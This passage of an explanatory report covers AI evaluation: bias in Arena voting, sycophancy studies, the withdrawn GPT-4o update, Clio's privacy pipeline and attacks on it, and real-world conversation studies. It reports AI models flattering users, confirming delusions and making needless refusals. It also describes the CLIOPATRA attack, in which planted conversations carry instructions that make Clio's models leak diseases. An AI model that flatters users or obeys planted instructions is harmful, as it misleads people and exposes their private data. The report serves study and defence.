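Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The software then puts the four differences on a common scale and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

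Each z is one of the style differences, and its γ measures how strongly that difference sways voters. Maximum likelihood, the method used for the ordinary ranking, estimates the strengths and the γs together. It can separate them because the same model writes a longer reply than its opponent in some battles and a shorter one in others. If models win more often when their replies happen to be longer, the γ for length accounts for that part of their success. The adjusted score uses only the strengths, so it estimates how a model would do if both replies had the same style.

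Length mattered most by far, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. On the Arena scale, a one-unit difference in length was worth about 43 points, while a one-unit difference in any other feature was worth five or less. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the γ for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long replies tend to contain more lists.

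The correction changed many ranks:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models lost the most, which suggests that style had hidden some of their weaknesses. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, so voters must have liked something about its answers other than their length and layout.

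### What the correction misses

Style control can give a model too little credit. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes a reply longer and may also make it better. The formula captures only the link between length and winning, so it may count some of the improvement as style. The organisers said they wanted to run randomised trials, which could show whether length itself wins votes.

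The formula can correct only for what the software counts, which is a more serious problem for a test of behaviour. Suppose the visitor with the lease clause wrongly believes that her landlord can't raise the rent this year. One model agrees with her, and the other politely points to the sentence that allows the increase. Both replies are 150 tokens of plain text, so all four style differences are zero. If she votes for the model that agreed, the formula attributes the whole vote to that model's strength, and the model's adjusted score rises because it told her something false.

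In 2025 LMArena tried to account for more of what voters respond to. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version of its formula that also includes the number of emojis in a reply and the reply's tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of about 100 points. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributed this to visitors who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the correction, xAI's Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

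As with length, cheerful replies may have won partly because they were better. Tone is also a poor measure of flattery, since a model can cheerfully tell a user that she is wrong or neutrally agree with her mistake.

### Do voters like models that agree with them?

In AI research, sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them when they need a correction. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in three collections of human votes. They work at Meta, which develops its own language models.

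The study used 12,759 Chatbot Arena battles in which the user had made at least one claim. A language model rated each reply from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it) and labelled the claim itself as valid, invalid, contested and so on. In a check on 299 examples, the model agreed with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

The winning reply was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of battles, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. When the replies differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one therefore won about 59% of the time, the win rate expected from a 63-point rating lead.

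Some of this preference is harmless, because a model should agree with a user who is right. The net difference was 14.2 points for valid factual claims, but 23.4 points for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, such as a user's insistence that he did nothing wrong in a quarrel. The researchers reported only categories with more than 100 comparisons. Even if this category barely passed that threshold, its margin of error would be about 13 points, so voters would still show a clear preference for agreement with invalid claims. The overall preference was also stronger when more was at stake for the user (16.3 points versus 7.8).

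The other two collections gave different results. In HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic, the difference was 10.6 points overall but only 3.4 for invalid moral and personal claims. In Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study diverse values, the overall difference was 1.5 points, and voters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to invalid moral and personal claims.

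Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems fair for the three collections together, but the results are less reassuring for Chatbot Arena, where the largest difference they highlight was for claims that a model should have challenged. Still, the two replies in a battle usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won for some other reason. The researchers also didn't train a model on these votes to see whether it became more sycophantic.

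Replacing voters with an AI judge may not solve the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers had Claude write marking instructions for 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". An AI judge then used the instructions to train a small Llama model. After training for these qualities, the model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% after training for their opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers chose these qualities because they were likely to produce it.

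Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average, the largest effect in the study. Votes on replies written without a profile may therefore understate how much a model flatters users it has information about.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users preferring worse behaviour comes from ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

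OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the April update. In one stage of training, several reward signals rate a model's replies to prompts, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

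Before the release, the company's standard behaviour tests generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Such tests track thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and how people use the model. The users seemed to like the new version.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unease, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

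The A/B tests used fresh prompts from real users. They still missed the fault because they measured much the same thing as the new training signal: whether people liked the replies.

OpenAI watched the model for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

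OpenAI published no figures from the A/B tests and described its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. User feedback also helped expose the problem after the release, when far more people had tried the model and could complain in their own words instead of only choosing between replies.

The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

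### Voters have become harder to please

A vote also depends on what the voter has come to expect. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* measured how voters' expectations changed by comparing results for pairs of fixed-version models with the same pairs' earlier results. It used 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast from May 2023 to August 2024.

The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Between mid-2023 and 2024, it rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

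The share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, so harder questions do not fully explain the rise. A change in who was voting does not fully explain it either, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month among 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. They identified voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may have been several people. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

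The researchers think people judge a model against the AI they have got used to, so a model that stays the same seems to get worse. This explanation fits the data, but the votes can't show whether people had raised their standards or were just reading more closely and noticing more faults.

The order of the models was much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair won the same share of decisive votes at the end of the period as at the start. But because Chatbot Arena counts "both are bad" as a tie, harsher voters can still narrow the gaps between scores even when the models haven't changed. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes. Its lead is about 75 points if 64% of all votes are decisive, but only about 58 if 50% are.

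Rising standards also make it misleading to compare approval across years. By August 2024, the average model on the site had an expected score of about 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes had risen from 19.4% to 20.6%. The researchers suggest keeping some unchanged models on the site as a reference. When they used other models' results to correct for the shift, the average rise for 18 frequently tested models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

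### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes they would have to delete to change the top of a leaderboard. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss affects its score about 19 times as much as a win.

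| Source of votes | Votes deleted to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

These figures describe the worst case, because the researchers searched for the votes that mattered most. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, which their overlapping confidence intervals also show. When the researchers applied the Bradley–Terry model to professional basketball, deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

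But in some arenas, deleting a small share of votes moved a model out of first place even though it was clearly first after allowing for confidence intervals.

Huang, Shen and colleagues think MT-Bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. The MT-Bench data also covered only six models, so the gap between first and second place may have been larger. To make arenas more reliable, the researchers recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out uninformative prompts and checking the quality of votes.

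### Could someone rig the vote?

If a few votes can matter that much, a company might be tempted to cast some itself. The site hides the models' names to prevent this, but researchers have shown that hiding them is not a complete defence.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study carried out with the site's developers, used an offline copy of the site to estimate that an attacker could change the ranking with roughly a thousand dishonest votes. The attacker would have to submit far more prompts than votes to find enough battles with the right model. In one simulation, moving a model from third place to first took 1,668 votes and 110,000 prompts.

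Dishonest votes on other models can also raise a model's rank, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates all the scores together. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used this to raise models' ranks with only hundreds of new votes, in a simulation that started from about 1.7 million real ones.

The following year, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public votes. When the researchers allowed manipulated votes equal to about a tenth of the data, each kind could raise a model by as many as 15 to 20 places, and together they could raise one by up to 45. Gains of two or three places took manipulated votes equal to less than 2% of the data. The live site has many more votes, so reaching the same percentages there would take many more manipulated votes.

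None of these simulations had to get past the site's defences. By January 2025, Chatbot Arena already blocked bots, limited how quickly people could vote and looked for malicious users. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. According to the study done with the developers, such measures make an attack much more expensive. At that time, the organisers knew of no attempt to rig the leaderboard, though a careful one might have gone unnoticed.

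### The case for votes

Many requests have no correct answer to check against. If someone asks for a speech for his sister's wedding, an answer key could be used to check whether the reply mentions the couple's names and lasts three minutes, but not whether he would be happy to read it aloud. He is the best judge of that, and a vote is an easy way to record his opinion.

Votes can also reveal faults that a fixed test would miss. Voters objected to Claude's needless refusals without anyone first having to decide which requests a model should accept. Voters' standards also rise over time, which shows developers that people now expect more, whereas a reply scored against an answer key from 2023 would always get the same mark.

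Even in the GPT-4o case, the A/B tests seem to have correctly shown that users liked the new version. OpenAI mistakenly treated that approval as sufficient evidence that the model behaved well. A separate sycophancy test, using claims the testers knew to be false, could have revealed the flattery without relying on users to notice it.

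## How can a company study real conversations without people reading them?

People tell chatbots about illnesses, family quarrels and business plans, so companies have good reasons to keep staff from reading these conversations, and there are far too many to read anyway. Instead, a company can have a language model read them and show analysts only summaries of large groups of conversations.

Anthropic built a system of this kind called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system's stages and their own tests of it.

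### One conversation, stage by stage

Suppose a user named Dana Whitlock tells Claude that she lives at 14 Mill Lane in Harrogate, that she has asthma, and that her landlord has ignored a broken boiler for three weeks. She asks for a firm letter to send him.

First, a small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. The company instructs the model to leave out names, addresses and other personal details, so it might write, "The user asked for a letter to a landlord about a heating repair." Each answer is called a "facet" of the conversation. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

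Next, software groups that sentence with others of similar meaning, again by comparing lists of numbers. The method, called k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each sentence to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Dana's request ends up among letters about damp, deposits and broken locks.

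Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A limit on conversations alone wouldn't be enough, because one person might have fifty conversations about the same boiler.

A larger model, again instructed to omit private information, reads a sample of the sentences in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary. Dana's group might be titled "Write letters to landlords about repairs". Another model rates the text's privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify one person or a small group, 3 means it might narrow the field to a few thousand people, and 5 means it identifies nobody. Clio removes groups that score below 3.

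Finally, a model arranges the groups in a hierarchy. The landlord letters might go under "Help with housing problems", which might in turn go under "Give legal and practical advice". An analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones without seeing anything Dana wrote. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

### How accurate are the groups?

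Anthropic's staff did read some conversations to check the system. They took 100 conversations at random and 100 that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, compared each with Clio's description of it, and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where Clio left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The reviewers also checked 5,904 of Clio's assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong there.

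A larger test used 19,476 conversations that Claude wrote on 20 broad topics in 15 languages, so the researchers knew each conversation's topic in advance. Clio described and grouped the conversations without being given the topics, then matched each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%. Some of those topics overlapped, and Claude may have been evasive both in writing the conversations and in describing them.

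These results are good, but the test was fairly easy. Claude wrote each conversation to fit one topic, and models from the same family then had to recognise that topic. Real conversations are messier. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in a single group.

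A bigger problem for behavioural testing is that the accuracy checks covered only what conversations were about, not judgments of how Claude behaved. Anthropic warns researchers not to cite the 2024 figures in support of such judgments. If an analyst asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will name a fault even when Claude behaved well. The group titles can then exaggerate that fault. For example, agreeing with a user may become "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats may become "overconfidence".

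Clio's instructions encourage this by favouring titles that clearly describe harm. That is sensible when searching for misuse, where missing a case can be harmful, but it makes faults look more common than they are. Anthropic advises researchers to allow a "nothing notable" answer and to use fixed categories to measure how common a fault is. Two runs on the same conversations also produce different groups, so a group's size is a poor measure of how often something happens.

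### How much private information gets through?

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy on 5,000 real conversations, using the auditing model to score the text at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which counts as private. Among the descriptions from the first stage, the share fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the final group summaries scored 5, and none scored below 4.

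If each group contained about 100 conversations, as in the researchers' cost estimate, the sample of 5,000 conversations produced only about 50 group summaries. Finding no leaks in 50 summaries is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

The result also depends on how accurate the auditor is. The researchers found it 98% accurate on 1,237 examples, but they had made the private examples by adding fictional personal details to harmless summaries. A model that reliably detects an added name or address may still miss a combination of ordinary facts that identifies someone.

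### Finding misuse and checking classifiers

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the audit. A few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. Clio therefore keeps people from reading conversations during research, but only reduces how many they read when the company enforces its rules.

In one case, Clio found a large group of requests, sent from many accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts generating spam, which Anthropic then banned. Clio also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and others that shared an elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Because it groups conversations by meaning, it caught some attempts at misuse that a search for matching phrases would have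 missed.

The groups can also reveal weaknesses in safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 sampled conversations was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

The disagreements were more useful. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, probably because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a group devoted to "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

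The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct for this comparison. In a check on 200 conversations, the ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human ones, which is good but leaves room for error. The safety team can therefore use disagreements between Claude and the classifier to decide where to look, but a person still has to judge which one was wrong.

### An attack with planted conversations

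*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could get past all of Clio's protections at once. Kairouz works at Google and helped develop Urania, a competing system.

The researchers assumed that the attacker knew a user's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn which of 47 diseases the user had. The attacker also knew how Clio worked, could open accounts to send messages to Claude, and could read the published summaries.

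The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same group. The planted text includes instructions telling Clio's models to keep the medical details. The planted conversations also make the group large enough to publish, even though it includes only one real patient.

The researchers built and attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system, not the live one. They gave the copy 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and added invented medical conversations as targets. They ran it with four families of models. An attacker who saw no summaries and guessed from the known facts was right 22% of the time.

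| Models running the copy of Clio | Disease correct, best attack | Disease named without guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% |

In the last column, the attacker named a disease only if a summary revealed it, and was almost always right. The study's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, but Anthropic runs Clio on Claude and wrote its instructions for Claude, so the 17% is more relevant. That is still a serious leak for a system meant to reveal nothing about individuals.

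The first layer failed before the attacker did anything. Of Claude's descriptions of the target conversations, 49% still included the disease and 53% the gender. Clio's instructions mention names and addresses but not diseases, so Claude may have treated diseases as allowed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Clio paper promises much broader privacy than those instructions cover.

The minimum group size failed because the attacker could supply the other members. The audit also failed in a version of the test where the attacker knew five symptoms. The auditor flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed the disease across the four model families. It gave more than half of them the top score, often because they contained no names. The auditor has only the summary and can't tell what the attacker already knows. A stranger probably couldn't identify a 61-year-old woman from a bad cough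 and a history of tuberculosis, but her neighbour might.

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude and five known symptoms, it revealed the disease for 26% of targets when there were 1,000 conversations, 8% when there were 10,000 and 2% when there were 100,000.

### Could it happen in practice?

When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it said planting conversations was possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question Anthropic was studying. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample and get past a human review of every summary.

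Random sampling is a strong defence. If a study draws one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to send about 49,000. Even then, Dana's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn, and the attacker could not raise that chance.

Human review is a less certain protection, because an attack can hide the disease in a summary about an ordinary-looking topic. The researchers designed such an attack, and with Claude it revealed the disease for 25% of targets, almost as many as the undisguised version.

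Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from summaries the company planned to publish. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project by its distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't test planted conversations. They add that Anthropic now lets outside researchers design studies, so a dishonest researcher or an acquaintance could know in advance what to plant. Anthropic says it reviews every design closely. These published summaries probably pose very little risk to any one user, but that depends on the attack staying impractical, because the models did not reliably protect the information.

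### What a formal guarantee costs

A company can reduce the risk by having models choose from fixed lists of labels instead of writing free text. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use has classifiers do this after it removes personal details. OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed labels leave much less room for a leak, but they can't reveal a kind of conversation that nobody thought to list.

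Differential privacy goes further by limiting how much any one conversation can affect what a company publishes. The software adds random noise, so the results would probably look much the same with or without that conversation. A number called ε sets the limit. Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance called δ.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to conversation summaries. It groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise to the centres and sizes of the groups. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summaries receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations or descriptions of them.

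The researchers tested Urania on a public set of a million conversations collected through Chatbot Arena's website. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The table shows the total ε used across all steps.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Largest possible change in probability | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 5 | 148 times | 7.8% |
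| Medium | 8 | about 3,000 times | 27.1% |
| Loose | 14 | about 1.2 million times | 46.1% |
| Loosest | 17 | about 24 million times | 72.3% |
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |

At the strictest privacy setting, Urania produced about 300 groups instead of 3,700 and missed more than nine tenths of the topics. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds of topic disappeared first, but small groups are the most likely, because the same amount of noise affects them more. This would make rare faults in a model's behaviour harder to find.

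Even the strictest setting allows a 148-fold change in probability, but these limits are worst cases, and real leaks are usually much smaller. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with an ε of 25, far looser than any setting in the table, the diseases the attack named were right only 48% of the time with Claude's models, compared with 100% for Clio. At an ε of 50, the figure was 65%.

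The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so if Dana writes to the chatbot ten times about her boiler, the limit on what the results can reveal about her is much weaker.

An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the ordinary ones 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because Urania's were more concise. But when it scored each kind separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so neither described individual conversations well.

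*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that Google has since used Urania to study real users' image-generation prompts. Other researchers are trying to keep more detail. *SHIP* (2026) presents a newer system and compares it with Urania, which it treats as a differentially private version of Clio.

### Who is missing, and who can check

The published results of Anthropic's 2024 Clio study cover only conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. They exclude the Team and Enterprise plans and the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The results would therefore miss bad behaviour by a bank's customer-service assistant or a coding agent inside a large firm. Anthropic does run safety searches on some API conversations, but only authorised staff can see the results.

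The minimum group sizes also exclude anything unusual. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't reliably find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour never occurs.

Until recently, only the company chose which questions to study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, drawn from the Free, Pro and Max plans. The studies included conversations with the coding agent Claude Code only if the user had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

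The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and the company released the same summaries and counts to the public. But Anthropic had the final say over what the researchers received. It edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, including some that described how users got around Claude's safeguards.

None of the outside researchers could read the conversations, so they couldn't check whether the summaries were right. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude receives, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic admits such errors are hard to catch. It withdrew all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had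 misled the model.

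## What have real conversations shown about how models behave?

Studies of real conversations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models mostly give the competent, polite help their developers intended. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude, each of the most serious faults researchers looked for occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. These faults were much more common when people asked about relationships or health. Users tended to rate the conversations that contained them highly.

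### The values in Claude's replies

When a question has no single right answer, a model has to treat some considerations as more important than others. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied which ones Claude favours. They took 700,000 Claude.ai conversations, from free and Pro users, from one week in February 2025 and used a model to remove those that were mostly about facts, which left 308,210. About nine in ten conversations in the original sample were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

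The researchers defined a value as any consideration of what is good or important that seemed to shape a reply. For example, if someone complains that her job doesn't match her role and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the reply expresses "personal agency". Claude itself read the conversations and listed the values through the Clio pipeline.

It found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

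Most of this describes an assistant doing its job politely. It doesn't show that the assistant did the job well, because a thorough reply can still be wrong.

A second classifier judged how Claude responded to the user's own values:

| Claude's response | Share of the 308,210 conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
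| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No clear values from the user | 35.7% |

When users expressed or implied a value, Claude supported it about two thirds of the time and resisted it about 8% of the time. It mostly resisted strongly when users asked for harmful or unethical material, such as hacking techniques. Claude tended to reframe what people said when they discussed their mental health or relationships.

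It is hard to say whether this is too much support. In about a fifth of its supportive responses, Claude expressed the same value as the user, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether that was sensible or sycophantic. The classifier also exaggerated Claude's support when users asked for persuasive writing. If someone asks for a social media post in favour of a cause, Claude has to argue for it, whatever it would have said if asked for advice.

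A few values were ones Anthropic would not want, including "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Most appeared in about 0.01% of conversations each, or roughly 30. The researchers suspected that many came from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. They passed the patterns to Anthropic's safety teams.

To check the labels, six reviewers read 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases and for the type of response in 90%. The team did not measure whether two reviewers would have agreed about the same conversation. A sample of 80 is also very unlikely to include a value that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, so the check provides little evidence about the rare exceptions, which matter most for safety.

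### When a model does someone's thinking

A supportive model can do harm by encouraging a false belief or by making decisions that users should make for themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for these harms in more recent conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They define a situation as disempowering to the extent that a person in it has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't really her own, or acts against her values.

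A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects.

Suppose a woman asks a model why her boyfriend takes hours to answer her texts. A reply that he is definitely seeing someone else may distort her view of reality. If she accepts the model's verdict that he is a bad person, its moral judgment may replace hers. If she sends a break-up message exactly as the model wrote it, she may do something she wouldn't have chosen to do.

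Each kind of potential has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and telling a user that he is right about a government plot is severe.

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233, about 7% of the sample.

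This screening step saved a lot of computing but missed some relevant conversations. When the researchers ran both models on 5,000 other conversations, Haiku kept almost 90% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe. If it missed the same share in the main sample, the true rates would be about 13% higher than the published ones.

The severe rate for reality distortion was 0.076%, or roughly 1 in 1,300 according to Anthropic. The table's severe rate for action distortion comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and its severe rate for value judgments comes from an unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*. Both rates fit the range in the study. The last column divides the whole sample by the number of moderate and severe conversations the researchers analysed.

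| Kind of potential | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 210 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | about 1 in 190 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 110 |

Action distortion was the most common kind overall but the rarest at the severe level. Many people ask a chatbot to write a difficult message for them, but few hand over most of their decisions.

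The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. Software made up around 40% of the traffic, which kept the overall rate low. A chatbot used mainly for personal advice would have a higher rate even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

When Claude distorted reality, it did so mostly by agreeing with users and rarely by inventing information. A user would suggest something, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build on the confirmation. In one group of conversations, people believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as evidence.

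### From a rate to a count

A rate of 0.076% sounds reassuring, but a popular chatbot has a huge number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues suppose that one has 100 million a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

At that rate, 76,000 conversations a day would carry severe potential for reality distortion, or nearly 28 million a year.

The rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample, so sampling error would change the daily count by only about 4,400 in either direction.

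Mistakes by the grader could matter much more. To check Opus, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. That is good agreement for such a subtle judgment, but 50 conversations are too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms. If Opus wrongly rated 0.5% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, it would have made about 550 mistakes, nearly half of the 1,140. It may also have missed severe cases, which would make the true count higher. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

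The calculation also counts conversations rather than people, so a man who asks every evening whether his neighbours are spying on him adds seven conversations a week. The rate comes from Claude and may be wrong for other companies' chatbots, which behave differently and have different users.

### Users liked these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

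Ratings were well below average when users had visibly acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. But they stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because the users didn't know it was false.

These ratings resemble the A/B tests of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, in which users also seemed to like a flattering model. The pattern held in every subject area, so a preference for personal topics doesn't explain it. Still, nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users.

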